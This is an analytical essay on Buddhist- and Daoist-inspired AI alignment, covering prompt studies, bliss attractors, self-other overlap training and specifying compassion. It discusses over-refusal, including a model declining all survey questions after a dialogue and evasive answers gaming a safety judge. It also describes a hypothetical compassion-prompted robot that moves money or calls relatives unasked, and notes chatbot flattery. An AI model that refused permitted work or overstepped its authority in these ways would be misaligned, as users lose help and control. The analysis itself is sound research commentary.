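The tax evader row is the most useful in the table. Models told that they were criminals became warier of everything, so a researcher who looked only at harmful requests might wrongly conclude that they had become safer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected the identity in all 173 recorded attempts to give it the first survey as a tax evader.

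To account for over-refusal, the study averages the share of harmful requests that a model answers safely and the share of harmless ones that it doesn't fully refuse. With invented numbers, a model at 50 and 95 per cent scores 72.5. A prompt that moves those figures to 80 and 94 raises the score to 87, while one that moves them to 80 and 60 lowers it to 70. The contemplative prompt did well on this combined measure, which is a clear advance on the pilot. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored answers only for harmful content, not for wisdom or warmth. Its scores closely matched those of a stronger OpenAI model on 5,450 answers, but related models can make the same mistakes.

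The evidence comes from four of the eight models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Grok 4.3. Three others scored near the ceiling, and Qwen3 235B went out of service before the researchers could run the harmless requests.

Both tests could also reward evasive answers. Suppose a model answered every question with a few gentle sentences about interdependence. The judge would label the answers to harmful requests safe, because its instructions count answers with no informative content as safe. It might well not label the answers to harmless requests as full refusals, because the model hadn't refused. The model would then get an excellent combined score without answering harmless questions, such as how to stop a Python process. The researchers also cut off each answer to a harmful request at 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words, so a long contemplative opening could push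 the dangerous details past the end. Neither problem necessarily occurred. A tester could rule them out by allowing longer answers and checking whether the answers to harmless questions were correct.

The study compares the contemplative prompt with identities, but not with an ordinary ethical text of 171 words. It therefore doesn't show whether the principles matter or whether a page of good professional guidance would have the same effect.

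It also does not show that changed beliefs caused the safer answers. Of 39 dimensions of belief, moral relativism, the view that moral standards are cultural and that no outside standard can judge them, had the shifts that most closely followed changes in safety (a correlation of 0.66). The tax-evader prompt also pushed models towards relativism, and it made them safer mainly by making them refuse. When two prompts each increase both relativism and safety, these can correlate even if neither affects the other. Relativism also correlated with more refusals of harmless requests (0.53), which fits that explanation.

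### Spiritual bliss

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that when two copies of its Claude model talked freely to each other, they drifted towards profuse gratitude and abstract spiritual language. The company called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues looked for a bliss state in seven models. In each conversation, two copies of the same model exchanged 60 messages, beginning with "Hello!", after being told they had complete freedom to explore. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then classified each transcript into one of six phases, which ran from ordinary conversation through philosophy and gratitude to meditative language and finally to extremely compressed messages of symbols and short phrases. The researchers counted the last two phases as bliss.

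One conversation between copies of Sonnet ended in declarations of peaceful silence, but two copies of GPT-4.1 nano wrote a myth about a "First Weaver" and then explained how to lay it out as a PDF. Two copies of Grok 4.3 followed a lawsuit about flooding through a series of procedural hearings.

The judge recognised bliss partly by words such as "oneness", "emptiness" and "eternal", so the classification describes a style of writing. That style could have a fairly ordinary cause. Each copy tends to agree with the last message and add a little to it, so after thirty rounds of mutual appreciation the messages express little except gratitude. This mechanism is a guess, but it doesn't require the models to have discovered anything.

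The researchers then put each finished dialogue before the harmful requests and retested six of the models. They also tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on the harmful requests.

| Model | Usually reached bliss? | Change in safe answers after dialogue | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Yes | Large rise | No increase |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Yes | Large rise | No increase |
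| Qwen3 235B | Yes | Large rise | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Already near the ceiling | Not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | Already near the ceiling | Not tested |
| Grok 4.3 | No | Smaller rise | About six times as many |
| GPT-4.1 nano | No | Marginal rise | Varied little |

Of the 30 dialogues among the six models that took the surveys, 21 reached bliss. Safety improved more after those dialogues than after the other nine, but the two groups came largely from different models. Suppose that any long, friendly conversation adds 30 points to Gemini's safety score and 2 points to GPT-4.1 nano's. The blissful group would then show a much larger gain even if bliss had no effect, because it includes Gemini. Lopez-Sola and colleagues make this point themselves.

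In a further check on DeepSeek V4 Flash, some dialogues opened with an arithmetic problem instead of a greeting and never reached bliss, but the model still gave fewer harmful answers afterwards. The researchers conclude that much of the effect may come from extended conversation in a stable style, with the spiritual content contributing less. A better comparison would have one model produce many dialogues of both kinds.

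Conversation can also make a model less cooperative in general. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 42 questions of the second survey when they were presented alone, but declined all 42 when they followed its own dialogue. It wrote that it wouldn't go back to acting as if it were certain. That may be admirable, but a hospital would want to know that a long conversation between two copies of Haiku could have this effect.

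### Counselling and training

*Toward Contemplative LLM*, the proposal for mental-health applications, could supply some of the missing comparisons. Its designers have built a system that lets researchers swap models, tests and measures without rewriting the rest, and apply one test's measures to another's answers. As of July 2026, they were still developing the part that handles contemplative prompts and had reported no results for such prompts. They note that a new model can make earlier findings obsolete almost immediately, which is a good reason to build a reusable test instead of running another single experiment. With the finished system, a researcher could give a model the same distressed messages under a contemplative prompt and under an ordinary counselling guideline, then assess the answers with measures that neither prompt's author had chosen.

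Training, unlike prompting, changes the model itself. To reduce deception, Laukkonen and colleagues suggest self-other overlap, a method that trains a model to process itself and others more similarly. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues presented it in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024). It is probably the closest current engineering method to training for non-duality.

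A simple version starts with pairs of sentences, such as "You will lose your savings" and "The old man will lose his savings". Each sentence produces a list of n numbers inside the model, and training reduces the average squared difference between the two lists:

D = (1/n) Σ (selfᵢ − otherᵢ)²

If the numbers are (3, 1) for the model's own loss and (1, 1) for the old man's, then D = (4 + 0) / 2 = 2. Training could reduce D to 0 in either of two ways. Both lists might become (3, 1), so that the model represents his loss as it used to represent its own, or both might become (1, 1), so that it represents its own loss as it used to represent his. D measures only how much the lists differ, not how much concern the model has, so an engineer has to test separately what the model now does for other people.

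Too much overlap between self and other would also be a fault. The household robot must distinguish its own battery warning from the old man's heart monitor, and itself from the person who takes the pills. An engineer would therefore add a second term to the training objective to preserve ordinary performance, and check that the model can still answer questions about who did what to whom.

Honesty and compassion can also conflict. If a burglar asks the robot where the old man keeps his savings, a robot that has only become less willing to mislead people may tell him. A good test of overlap training would include people the robot should refuse and situations unlike the sentence pairs used in training.

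### From answers to actions

Prompt studies give little evidence of a stable disposition, because researchers always test the model with the prompt in place. To find out whether a model has become compassionate, they would have to remove the prompt or let somebody argue against it. In these studies, researchers make harmful requests one at a time and don't press the model after it refuses, whereas a visitor who wants the robot to hide a pill in the soup could keep asking all afternoon. Lopez-Sola and colleagues cite research in which models drifted from their instructions within a few rounds of conversation.

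The ease with which prompts change models' answers is a reason for doubt. In the worldview study, one sentence about tax evasion shifted models' moral opinions, and 171 words of Buddhist principles shifted them another way. Another prompt could presumably shift them again. The researchers hope to make the better state last by training a model on its own behaviour after a dialogue, which would at least allow a test without a prompt. They also suggest looking inside models for patterns of activity that correspond to a belief, then strengthening a pattern to see whether behaviour changes. A survey gives much weaker evidence that a worldview affects what a model does.

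A model that uses tools can write one thing and do another. Laukkonen and colleagues propose that such a model pause before each use of a tool and consider how the action would affect everyone involved. Their pilot didn't test this because GPT-4o had no tools. A suitable test would give the robot a simulated house with a medicine cabinet, a telephone and access to a bank account, and would score its recorded actions. Some scenarios should divide a harmful act into steps that are innocent on their own, such as looking up the dose of a sedative, opening the cabinet and warming the soup. A robot that reflects on each step separately may approve all three.

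Tests of Buddhist-inspired prompts should also include cases where nobody requests anything harmful. SOSBench and AILuminate measure whether a model does harm when a user asks for it, which is the typical failure of an obedient system. A system prompted to be compassionate and given access to a phone and a bank account is more likely to take well-meant actions that nobody asked for. It might cancel an elderly man's wine order, move his money to a safer account and call his daughter to report that he seems sad. A chatbot given the same prompt would only suggest these actions, and an LLM judge might give it a higher score for empathy.

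## Whether a practice can serve as a specification

A robot could pass every behavioural test and its makers could still be unsure whether it had wu-wei or compassion. Both come from traditions in which people change themselves over years of practice, usually under a teacher. Critics doubt that an engineer can turn such a practice into a statement of what a system must do. Some of their objections apply to any attempt to write ethics down, while others concern Buddhism in particular.

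### Writing down a skill

In chapter 13 of the *Zhuangzi*, a wheelwright called Bian sees his lord reading a book by dead sages and tells him that it contains only their dregs. The lord demands an explanation, on pain of death. Bian says that his chisel slides if he works it too gently and jams if he works it too hard. He can feel the right force in his hand, but he can't put it into words or teach it to his son, so at seventy he is still making wheels.

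*Compassion at the Frontier* (Scammell, 2025) reports that Ani Choyang, a Tibetan nun speaking at the 2025 Mind & Life Dialogue on AI in Dharamsala, India, had once been angry with her illiterate mother for not educating her. After many years of studying Buddhist philosophy, she decided that her mother had given her the best education there was, in respect, kindness and responsibility. If people learn kindness this way, a written specification may use the right words without conveying what they mean.

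McDowell (1979), writing in the tradition of Aristotle, makes the most careful case for this worry in *Virtue and Reason*. He describes kindness as a sensitivity, much like perception, to what a situation requires. Seeing the requirement is the kind person's whole reason for acting, so someone who also needed the prospect of a good reputation to act would not be showing kindness. This sensitivity must take in more than feelings. Suppose someone has come to think of his neighbour's ladder as his own and would be upset if it were returned. A kind person can tell that the neighbour's right to the ladder settles the matter, so nobody can be fully kind without a sense of fairness. McDowell concludes that the virtues are a single complex sensitivity. On this view, an engineer couldn't build a compassion module first and add fairness later.

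McDowell also denies that virtuous people always decide by weighing reasons. When courage requires someone to stand firm, the danger gives them no reason to run, because the situation silences that reason rather than outweighing it. A robot that maximises expected value, by contrast, adds up everything it scores. An engineer could imitate silencing by making the robot drop some terms when others are present, such as any benefit from spending the old man's savings when he hasn't agreed to it. She would then have to list which terms to drop and when. McDowell thinks no such list could be complete, because however subtle the rules were, applying them mechanically would eventually give a result that seemed wrong even to the person who wrote them.

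Ball, Helliwell and Rossi (2025), in *Can Machines Act Ethically?*, point out that this is in tension with ordinary ideas about rationality. A rational person acts consistently, and we naturally assume that consistent action must follow a rule. McDowell answers with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil told to keep adding 2 reaches 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, convinced that he is going on as before. Nothing he wrote earlier ruled this out. Even in arithmetic, a finite run of correct answers can't prove that an inner mechanism will produce the rest.

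These arguments weaken the claim that Asian ideas are especially unsuited to machines. If McDowell is right, no adult moral outlook can be fully written down as rules, including those machine ethics usually starts from. Even John Stuart Mill, a moral theorist himself, accepted that rules of conduct always need exceptions. Groff and Symons (2023) test the moral limits of machines against Aristotle's *phronimos*, the person of practical wisdom, and ask whether a machine could even in principle make wise judgement calls.

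Training by example also doesn't require a complete set of rules. The kind people McDowell has in mind learned mostly from cases and corrections, and a language model can learn from both. Bian couldn't explain his skill to his son in words, but a robot might learn it from ten thousand recordings of his hands.

Passamonti (2024) disagrees in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, arguing that the halting problem puts human-like moral reasoning beyond machines that infer moral principles from the bottom up. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. The worry is that a machine might work on a moral question forever, with no general way to know this beforehand. But Turing's proof only rules out a method that works for all programs. An engineer can still give the robot ten seconds and have it call a nurse if it has no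 answer by then. People can also deliberate endlessly, and they too have to act before they have finished.

Wittgenstein's pupil is a bigger problem for training by example. The formula 2n gives 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, while 2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) gives 2, 4, 6, 8, 34. Anyone who tests only the first four numbers can't tell the formulas apart, and for any longer list of tests, another formula passes them all and then gives different numbers from 2n.

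People could diverge in the same way, but mostly they don't. McDowell, following the philosopher Stanley Cavell, attributes this only to shared interests, feelings and judgements about what resembles what. A network trained on human writing has learned from the results of those shared reactions, but it may have nothing equivalent to guide it in an unfamiliar case. The comparison with Western ethics therefore shows that compassion is no harder to specify than courage or justice, but it gives engineers little help in specifying any of them.

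### Help without feeling

If people stay attuned to one another through shared feelings, a machine without feelings may lack something that compassion depends on. *Why machines cannot be moral*, an essay that draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, adds that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. A widow who tells the old man that grief eases speaks from experience, whereas his robot would be repeating what widows say.

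Laukkonen and colleagues answer that functional analogues could be enough. A functional analogue does the same job in a machine as an insight does in a person, such as a flexible prior in place of an understanding of emptiness. They describe compassion as fundamentally an orientation towards reducing suffering, which a person can have without any particular feeling. They also quote the Zen teacher Shunryū Suzuki as saying that, strictly speaking, there are no enlightened people, only enlightened activity. On this view, a machine could do what an enlightened person would do without experiencing anything.

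A driver who can't tell red from green can manage very well by remembering that the red light is at the top. Her method is a functional analogue of seeing red, and it works until she meets lights mounted sideways. A robot might likewise recognise distress by tears and a raised voice, and do well with most people, but miss a man who jokes when he is in pain. Engineers can look for such failures by testing unusual cases, and may be able to fix many of them. For a robot that fetches pills, an analogue that rarely fails could be enough.

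The reply works less well for non-duality. Laukkonen and colleagues observe in a footnote that non-dual awareness implies awareness, which the practitioner recognises as the same in subject and object. A machine with no awareness would have nothing to recognise. Its shared model of itself and the house might be useful, but it would be an analogue of something else. They also suggest that a sufficiently deep model might come to value other people's well-being by grasping that good experiences are valuable in themselves, and then allow in another footnote that experience may be necessary for a truly aligned AI. That suggestion is openly speculative, and it is in tension with their claim that analogues would do. Their safest position is that analogues may bring some of the benefits, which experiments can check, while the insight itself may be out of reach.

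The feelings of the person receiving help matter too. Scammell describes a talk in Dharamsala by Anat Perry about an online therapy company whose therapists could draw on a chatbot's suggestions. Users rated the chatbot's replies as more empathic and helpful than human ones, but the words felt empty once users learned where they came from. Perry suggested that human attention is valuable because people have so little of it to give, while a chatbot could be giving the same support in a million other conversations. Scammell gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. If Perry is right, part of the comfort comes from believing that somebody is there, and a robot can't honestly provide that part.

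At the same meeting, Thupten Jinpa, the Dalai Lama's longtime translator, proposed compassion as a criterion for evaluating AI. He also warned people never to attribute sentience to a machine, because doing so would undermine the standing of human beings. His criterion therefore has to concern how a machine treats people, regardless of what happens inside it.

### A sutra from a chatbot

A language model can write as if it had insight. In April 2025 the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who works part-time for Google, had a conversation of about 13,700 words with OpenAI's o3, a model since superseded. He began with the theory that the universe is conscious. He invited the model to play the conscious being it wanted to become, and had it meet Maitreya, the future Buddha. Finally he asked it to recite Maitreya's message, a "Xeno Sutra" too strange for any living human to grasp fully.

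The result has twelve verses, which mix emptiness with galaxies, algebra and an Egyptian hieroglyph. In *The Xeno Sutra*, Shanahan, Das and Thurman (2025) comment on it at length and with respect. Emptiness speaks in a chord of four notes, each containing the others, which they read as an image of things that exist only in relation to one another. Over two later verses, the reader finds a library and reads everything in it, and an author who has never existed before walks away. They take the library to be a model's training data and the author to be the trained model.

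Shanahan and colleagues also searched the internet for 27 of the text's odder phrases and found no trace of 21 of them, so the model was probably doing more than copying lines. But the text had several advantages. Shanahan chose it as the most striking of four versions he generated. He had asked for something barely legible, so an obscure passage counted as a success. Its readers included Robert Thurman, an eminent scholar of Tibetan Buddhism, who could find a great deal of meaning in a vague line. Shanahan and colleagues accept that such a text gains meaning from the depth of the commentary on it. They claim only that readers can find meaning and value in the text, and leave open where these come from.

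They also treat the conversation with the model as role play and deny that any reply is the AI's "true voice". Chatbots tend to please their users, so a chatbot may tell someone who wants to be the chosen messenger of a god-like being that they are. In their reading of the fifth verse, an AI that can recite the teaching still lacks true insight.

For an engineer, the study shows that fluent writing is weak evidence of understanding. Training data that included the Buddhist canon and centuries of commentary was enough for the model to produce writing that experts could enjoy interpreting. That doesn't mean the model had whatever the canon's writers hoped to awaken in their readers. Researchers could test this by asking the same model for a scripture that teaches an eternal, unchanging self, then giving scholars both texts without saying how they were produced. If the scholars found equal depth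 in each, that depth couldn't be a sign that the model had understood emptiness. Bian's point about books would then also apply to a model trained on them.

### A cure for an illness machines may not have

Buddhist teaching resembles a medical treatment. It says that life involves suffering, that suffering arises from craving, that it can end, and that there is a path to ending it. In most traditional forms, the path takes many lives and leads to release from rebirth, and a machine has no obvious place on it. Buddhaghosa, the author of the standard Theravāda manual, gives extensive advice to meditators who are still angry when they try to extend loving-kindness to an enemy. A robot with no anger would skip this exercise, and it is unclear what it would have learned.

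Secular mindfulness is the natural precedent for using only part of the Buddhist tradition. Since the late 1970s, clinics have taught patients meditation without mentioning rebirth. Laukkonen and colleagues use this precedent to answer the complaint that they are smuggling religion into engineering. Mindfulness-based cognitive therapy is now an established treatment, and they cite a meta-analysis of 111 randomised trials which found that mindfulness improves cognition. They add that engineers should leave out whatever is harmful in a tradition.

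Ronald Purser, a professor of management and a Buddhist teacher, argues in his 2019 book *McMindfulness* that mindfulness has already lost too much of its ethical teaching. Without that teaching, he says, it becomes a technique for coping with stress that leaves the causes alone. For example, an employer can offer overworked staff a meditation course instead of shorter hours. In an earlier essay, Purser and the Buddhist writer David Loy observed that a person can concentrate well while doing harm, as a sniper does.

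Defenders can fairly reply that a depressed patient who feels better has gained something, whatever the course left out, and that nobody has to choose between meditation and shorter hours. But Laukkonen and colleagues partly support Purser when they report that meditation seems to increase compassion particularly when the practice includes moral reflection. They also accept that people can misuse contemplative insights, citing the sinister guru as an example. For a machine, Purser's criticism would mean that a calm and attentive manner is compatible with almost any purpose, such as soothing a bank's customers when they have good reason to be angry.

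The precedent of secular mindfulness also supports less than its defenders need, because it involves only human practitioners. A mindfulness course drops the belief in rebirth, but the people who take it still suffer, notice their own thoughts and can report whether they feel better. A contemplative machine might do none of these things. The trials show that people can benefit from the practice without the doctrine, but they provide no evidence about a practitioner that has no suffering to relieve.

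Laukkonen and colleagues can again look for an analogue. A system that pursues one goal regardless of the damage has a fault that resembles craving. They also compare the Buddhist idea of ignorance to a mind that hides evidence from itself to reach the conclusion it wants. A language model that settles on an answer and then writes a justification for it has a similar fault, whether or not it feels anything. Still, similar faults can need different remedies. Meditation's success with people is a reason to try something like it on machines, but only a trial could show whether it works.

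### The axiom that nothing is fixed

Laukkonen and colleagues call their four principles "axiomatic". An engineer who makes emptiness an axiom seems to fix the teaching that nothing is fixed.

In the *Mūlamadhyamakakārikā*, Nāgārjuna warns against misunderstanding emptiness, which he compares to picking up a snake the wrong way. In another verse he says that the buddhas taught emptiness as a means of giving up all views, and that those who turn emptiness itself into a view are incurable. The snake comparison appears earlier in a Pāli discourse, where the Buddha applies it to people who learn his teachings only to win arguments. He then compares the teachings to a raft that a traveller builds to cross a river and leaves behind afterwards.

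Laukkonen and colleagues take account of this danger in their proposal for a Buddhist-inspired charter. They want the emptiness clauses to be open to question like all the others.

A clause that loosens itself may sound paradoxical, but the arithmetic can work. Suppose that every clause has a strength between 0 and 1, and that a fully trusted emptiness clause cuts every clause to a quarter of its strength. If c is the strength of the emptiness clause, each clause has strength

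1 − 0.75c

The emptiness clause is one of them, so c = 1 − 0.75c. The clause therefore weakens itself along with the rest and settles at a stable value of about 0.57. With these invented numbers, a clause against hiding pills in the soup also falls to 0.57. The machine can weaken every clause in its charter, but the formula it uses to do so stays fixed. An engineer could let it revise the formula too, but another procedure would then have to govern those revisions.

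Nāgārjuna answers the charge of inconsistency well in the *Vigrahavyāvartanī*, a shorter work of replies to critics. An opponent objects that if all statements are empty, Nāgārjuna's is too, and an empty statement can't refute anything. Nāgārjuna replies that a cart is also empty, yet it carries wood. Similarly, a fixed line of code can do its job without anybody taking it for an ultimate truth. A constant in a program isn't a form of clinging, because clinging is an attitude.

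This reply probably succeeds in defending the axiom, but it would defend any other fixed rule too. If a constant is harmless as long as nobody mistakes it for an ultimate truth, an engineer can also fix a rule against killing at full strength, and emptiness would give her no particular reason to loosen it.

Laukkonen and colleagues would prefer a machine to discover emptiness for itself rather than be given it as an instruction. They suggest that a machine might learn from experience that everything is impermanent, and that new evidence would keep this belief up to date. It might well learn this in a world that changes often, but the household robot could spend 1,000 days with an old man who never alters his routine. By a standard rule for learning from repeated events, a machine that started with no information about his habits would then put the chance of a change tomorrow at 1 in 1,002.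 It would have learned from experience that his habits are very nearly permanent, even though he will soon die.

### Two tests for one instruction

Suppose that an engineer puts "act with compassion" into the robot's specification. To check whether the robot complies, she needs a test. She might write either of these:

- **Relief:** an hour after each conversation, the old man's distress, on a scale from 0 to 10, is no higher than it was before.
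- **Candour:** a reviewer with the full record agrees that the robot gave him whatever true information he asked for.

Each is a reasonable reading of compassion, and a tester could apply either one. Then the hospital sends the robot the results of his biopsy, which are bad, and he asks whether they have come. His distress is at 3. With invented figures for the hour afterwards, his robot's options look like this:

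| What the robot does | Distress after an hour | Relief | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him gently and stays with him | 6 | Fails | Passes |
| Reads out the report and leaves | 9 | Fails | Passes |
| Says that nothing has come | 3 | Passes | Fails |
| Tells him to ask his doctor tomorrow | 5 | Fails | Fails |

No option passes both tests. The lie does better on the relief test because that test leaves out whatever he might have done with the truth, such as calling his daughter. The test also counts all distress as failure, although Laukkonen and colleagues observe that suffering is sometimes natural and necessary, as in raising a child. Measuring his distress after six months instead of an hour might help, but by then many other things would have affected it.

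A robot that stays with the patient and a robot that reads out the report and leaves score the same on the candour test. The test also doesn't cover anyone who doesn't ask, and a frightened or confused patient is among the least likely to ask a clear question. But Jinpa reported that the Dalai Lama often describes compassion as concern for others' well-being "with special attention to the vulnerable".

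The engineer could combine the tests by requiring the robot to choose the least distressing truthful answer. Only the gentle answer would pass. This is a better specification, and many doctors would approve of it. But she has chosen to rank truth above relief. The word "compassion" doesn't require that ranking, and the father in the *Lotus Sūtra*, who tricks his children out of a burning house, reverses it. Her rule also doesn't cover a man who has said that he never wants to know. She can add a clause for him, but McDowell would expect another awkward case to follow.

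Engineers often work with specifications that are incomplete in this way. A rule that a car must stop within forty metres keeps some bad cars off the road, though it doesn't define good driving. A specification could likewise list acts that compassion excludes, such as lying about a diagnosis or ignoring a call for help. A robot that avoided all of them might still be unkind, but the list would be useful as long as nobody sold the robot as compassionate on that basis.

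McDowell's account also suggests using kind people as the measuring instrument, since he thinks they can recognise what no code captures. Two experienced hospice nurses could each mark 100 recorded conversations as compassionate or not. Suppose that each passes 80 and they agree on 84. If they had marked at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on about 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Their agreement beyond chance, which statisticians call kappa, is

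(0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

Agreement between the two nurses is moderate. The engineer could rely on the conversations they judged alike but would have to treat the other 16 as open questions. If she then trained the robot to earn their approval, she would need new judges, because the robot might learn what impresses those two.

Laukkonen and colleagues expect companies to call their products "mindful" or "compassionate" for branding, and recommend independent certification like that used for organic farming. The comparison also illustrates a limit of certification, though they may not have intended it to. An organic inspector checks how a farmer grows carrots, but doesn't certify that they taste good. Similarly, an inspector of machines could check what data a company used, what its charter contained and whether the model paused to reflect before acting. This information would be useful,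 but it wouldn't settle whether the robot should have told the old man about his biopsy.

### Training the makers

Perhaps the people who build the machines should practise instead. A Buddhist teacher writing in Tricycle doubts that artificial compassion is possible and considers the slogan "intelligence as care" too little, too late. The teacher recommends that developers and users practise *appamada*, Pāli for vigilance and conscientiousness, which means living by a vow not to harm, noticing when one breaks it and changing course. In Dharamsala, the monastic scholar Geshe Thabke proposed compassion training for AI developers, though he also wanted contemplative texts in the training data and ethical values in the systems.

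Peter Hershock, the philosopher who warned of an "ethical singularity", has the most developed reasons for starting with people. In his talk at the Dialogue, as Scammell reports it, he accepted only up to a point that AI is a tool like a hammer. A person can put down a hammer, but once everyone else has organised their lives around a technology, someone who doesn't want it can no longer really opt out. He also called AI a "karmic accelerator", because it acts on people's values and intentions as well as amplifying them. On this account, even a well-specified machine would accelerate the carelessness of the people using it.

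Hershock's other argument is about effort, which Buddhists count among the *pāramitās*, the qualities a bodhisattva has to perfect. Technology companies promise a life in which machines anticipate every wish, and he thinks such a life would make the bodhisattva path very hard to begin. Scammell makes the related point that no AI can meditate for anyone else. Neither argument counts against every convenience. A robot that carries the old man's coal may leave him with more energy for things he cares about. But if it also remembers his friends' birthdays, writes to them and summarises their replies, it has taken over the attention that made them friends.

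Attention is central to Hershock's case. He says that people without freedom of attention can't have freedom of intention, and that every other freedom is then illusory or impossible. This is too strong, since someone who can't stop looking at her phone may still be free to change her job or her vote. It is quite plausible, though, that a system that constantly directs what people notice will gradually affect what they want. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to build a compassionate machine. Crude software loses people's attention when it annoys them, but a companion that was always patient, interested and kind could hold it all day. A machine that met the specification might therefore worsen the problem Hershock describes.

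Training the makers avoids the need to define compassion for a machine, but it is also hard to test, because an engineer's sincerity is no easier to inspect than a robot's. The teacher in Tricycle warns that good intentions can rest on self-interest that a person hasn't noticed, and that organisations may engage in "mindfulness washing". Purser's criticism applies here too, because a course may leave developers calmer while their company still earns money from every extra minute that users spend on its product. The teacher answers that people inside such institutions should create "wise friction" and that everyone should work to change the systems that reward the harm, which requires much more than meditation.

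A company could at least test whether compassion training improves its products. It could randomly assign half of sixty product teams to a course in compassion and the other half to an equally long course on interviewing users. A year later, outsiders could score the products without knowing which course each team took. The interviewing course serves as a comparison because any break from routine might make people more thoughtful. If the compassion group built better products, the company would have a reason to continue the training, even if nobody could explain what compassion is.

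Those engineers would still have to write specifications. An engineer who had practised for years would face the same table of options for the biopsy, and no amount of practice would produce an answer that passed both tests. But she might notice that neither test mentions the daughter, or ask why a hospital was sending such news to a robot.

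## Which tradition, whose reading and by what authority

An engineer who wants to build wu-wei or compassion into a machine has to choose an interpretation of it. Daoists and Buddhists have disagreed about these ideas for more than two thousand years, and some have used them in ways that no advocate of a compassionate machine would accept.

### The ruler who does nothing

Han Fei, a political thinker of the third century BCE, wrote for rulers who feared their own ministers. The *Han Feizi*, the book named after him, says, "The enlightened ruler reposes in nonaction above, and below his ministers tremble with fear."

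Han Fei advises the ruler to hide what he likes, because people will otherwise only act it out for him. King Ling of Chu liked slim waists, and his state filled with half-starved people. The ruler waits for each minister to propose a task, assigns it, and compares the result with the proposal. He rewards a match and punishes a mismatch, even when the minister has achieved more than he promised. In one story, the Marquis of Han falls asleep drunk, and the keeper of the royal hat lays a robe over him. The marquis punishes both the keeper of the robe, for neglecting his job, and the keeper of the hat, for doing work that wasn't his.

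The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legalism in Chinese Philosophy* notes that Han Fei echoes the *Laozi* when he tells the ruler to stay empty and tranquil. But he also changes a good deal. The sage in chapter 57 of the *Laozi* has no desires, whereas Han Fei's ruler has them and keeps them secret. In chapter 17, people under the best rulers say that the work happened by itself, while Han Fei's ruler takes the credit for successes and leaves his ministers to take the blame for failures.

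Han Fei's use of wu-wei as a technique of control has a basis in the Daoist books themselves. The sinologist Herrlee Creel found two senses of the term in them. One is a real lack of interest in taking part in human affairs, and the other is a technique for controlling them better. The *Laozi* also has a sage who keeps the people ignorant.

Han Fei's version of wu-wei is probably the easiest to turn into a design specification. A. C. Graham, whom the encyclopedia quotes, remarked that Han Fei's ruler has no functions that "an elementary computer" couldn't perform, and a program that compares proposals with results would be short. Han Fei also prefers instruments to skill. He writes that a good carpenter can judge a straight line by eye but will always measure it with a rule, whereas Bian the wheelwright couldn't put his skill into words. An engineer who picks the reading that is easiest to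 check may pick the one with the least ethical content. A household robot built on Han Fei's wu-wei would do nothing but record whether an old man's nurses had done what they said they would.

The state of Qin, which followed advice of this kind, unified China in 221 BCE and fell to a popular rebellion in 207. Later scholars blamed its harsh penalties and the mistrust at its court. One dynasty's collapse isn't enough to establish the cause, though, and later governments kept many of the same administrative methods for centuries.

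### Zen teachers and the war

In a 1943 book, the Japanese Zen master Yasutani Haku'un interpreted the Buddhist precept against killing. According to the translation in *An Ethical Critique of Wartime Zen* (Victoria, 2015), he told readers to kill everyone in the enemy army while "bearing in mind the truth of killing yet not killing." He added that sparing an enemy who ought to die would break the precept. His teacher, Harada Sōgaku, had written four years earlier that marching and shooting under orders manifested the highest wisdom. After the war both men had admirers in the West, and Yasutani became one of the most influential Zen teachers in the United States.

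Damien Keown, who reads compassion as a virtue, explained to Victoria how Mahāyāna ideas could permit killing. Some texts let a bodhisattva break the precepts out of compassion. A teacher can also argue from emptiness that good and evil don't really exist, or that nobody dies because there are no individual selves. Keown calls the argument from emptiness little more than sophistry, but he thinks the two ideas together can justify anything.

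Contemplative AI also combines emptiness with compassion. Laukkonen and colleagues rely on boundless care to keep emptiness from leading to indifference, but Yasutani appealed to compassion in the same passage that told soldiers to kill. He reinterpreted the precept against killing rather than discarding it, and a machine could do the same with a charter whose every clause depends on context.

Victoria's critics dispute how widely the guilt was shared. Satō (2008), in *D. T. Suzuki and the Question of War*, thanks him for exposing Buddhist complicity but defends Suzuki, the writer who did most to introduce Zen to the West and under whom Satō had worked. Satō checked Victoria's quotations against the Japanese. Victoria translates a phrase in an 1896 passage about taking up arms as "our country", but "one's country" is just as possible and would make the passage a general remark about states.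 Satō also cites private poems from February 1942 in which Suzuki tells the state that he despises it. Former students remembered Suzuki urging conscripts to come home alive, even as prisoners of war.

Victoria (2010), in *The "Negative Side" of D. T. Suzuki's Relationship to War*, answers with a treatment he admits is not "balanced". In his later article he quotes a piece Suzuki wrote in 1941 for the army's officers' journal, about abandoning life and rushing ahead. Satō and Kirchner (2010), in *Brian Victoria and the Question of Scholarship*, reply that Victoria has by then dropped several of his central charges. Suzuki's case remains open, but the case against Yasutani doesn't depend on it. According to an article on thezensite, Kubota Ji'un, who later led the group Yasutani founded, has called Victoria's account "mostly right".

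Victoria's quotations show that long training in non-duality didn't stop prominent teachers from calling for slaughter, but they don't show that the teaching caused any of this. Satō says that the Pure Land and Nichiren schools share the responsibility, so a Buddhist didn't need Zen to support the war. A review on thezensite adds that wartime Zen was mixed with Shinto, and that Victoria sometimes treats it as if it were Buddhism as a whole. To show that non-duality made things worse, a historian would have to compare Zen temples with others that faced the same government and police.

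Satō explains this by regarding meditation as value-neutral, so that it can serve good or evil until an ethical system guides it. Victoria objects that early Buddhists already distinguished good meditation from bad. In one Pāli discourse, a disciple says that the Buddha did not praise meditation absorbed in ill will. Keown goes further and makes ethics part of enlightenment, so that a master who justifies killing has at best a partial awakening. Keown's view protects the idea of enlightenment, but only by reclassifying people after they have failed. Nobody in 1930 could have used that view to decide which masters to trust, and it would not help anyone inspecting machines either.

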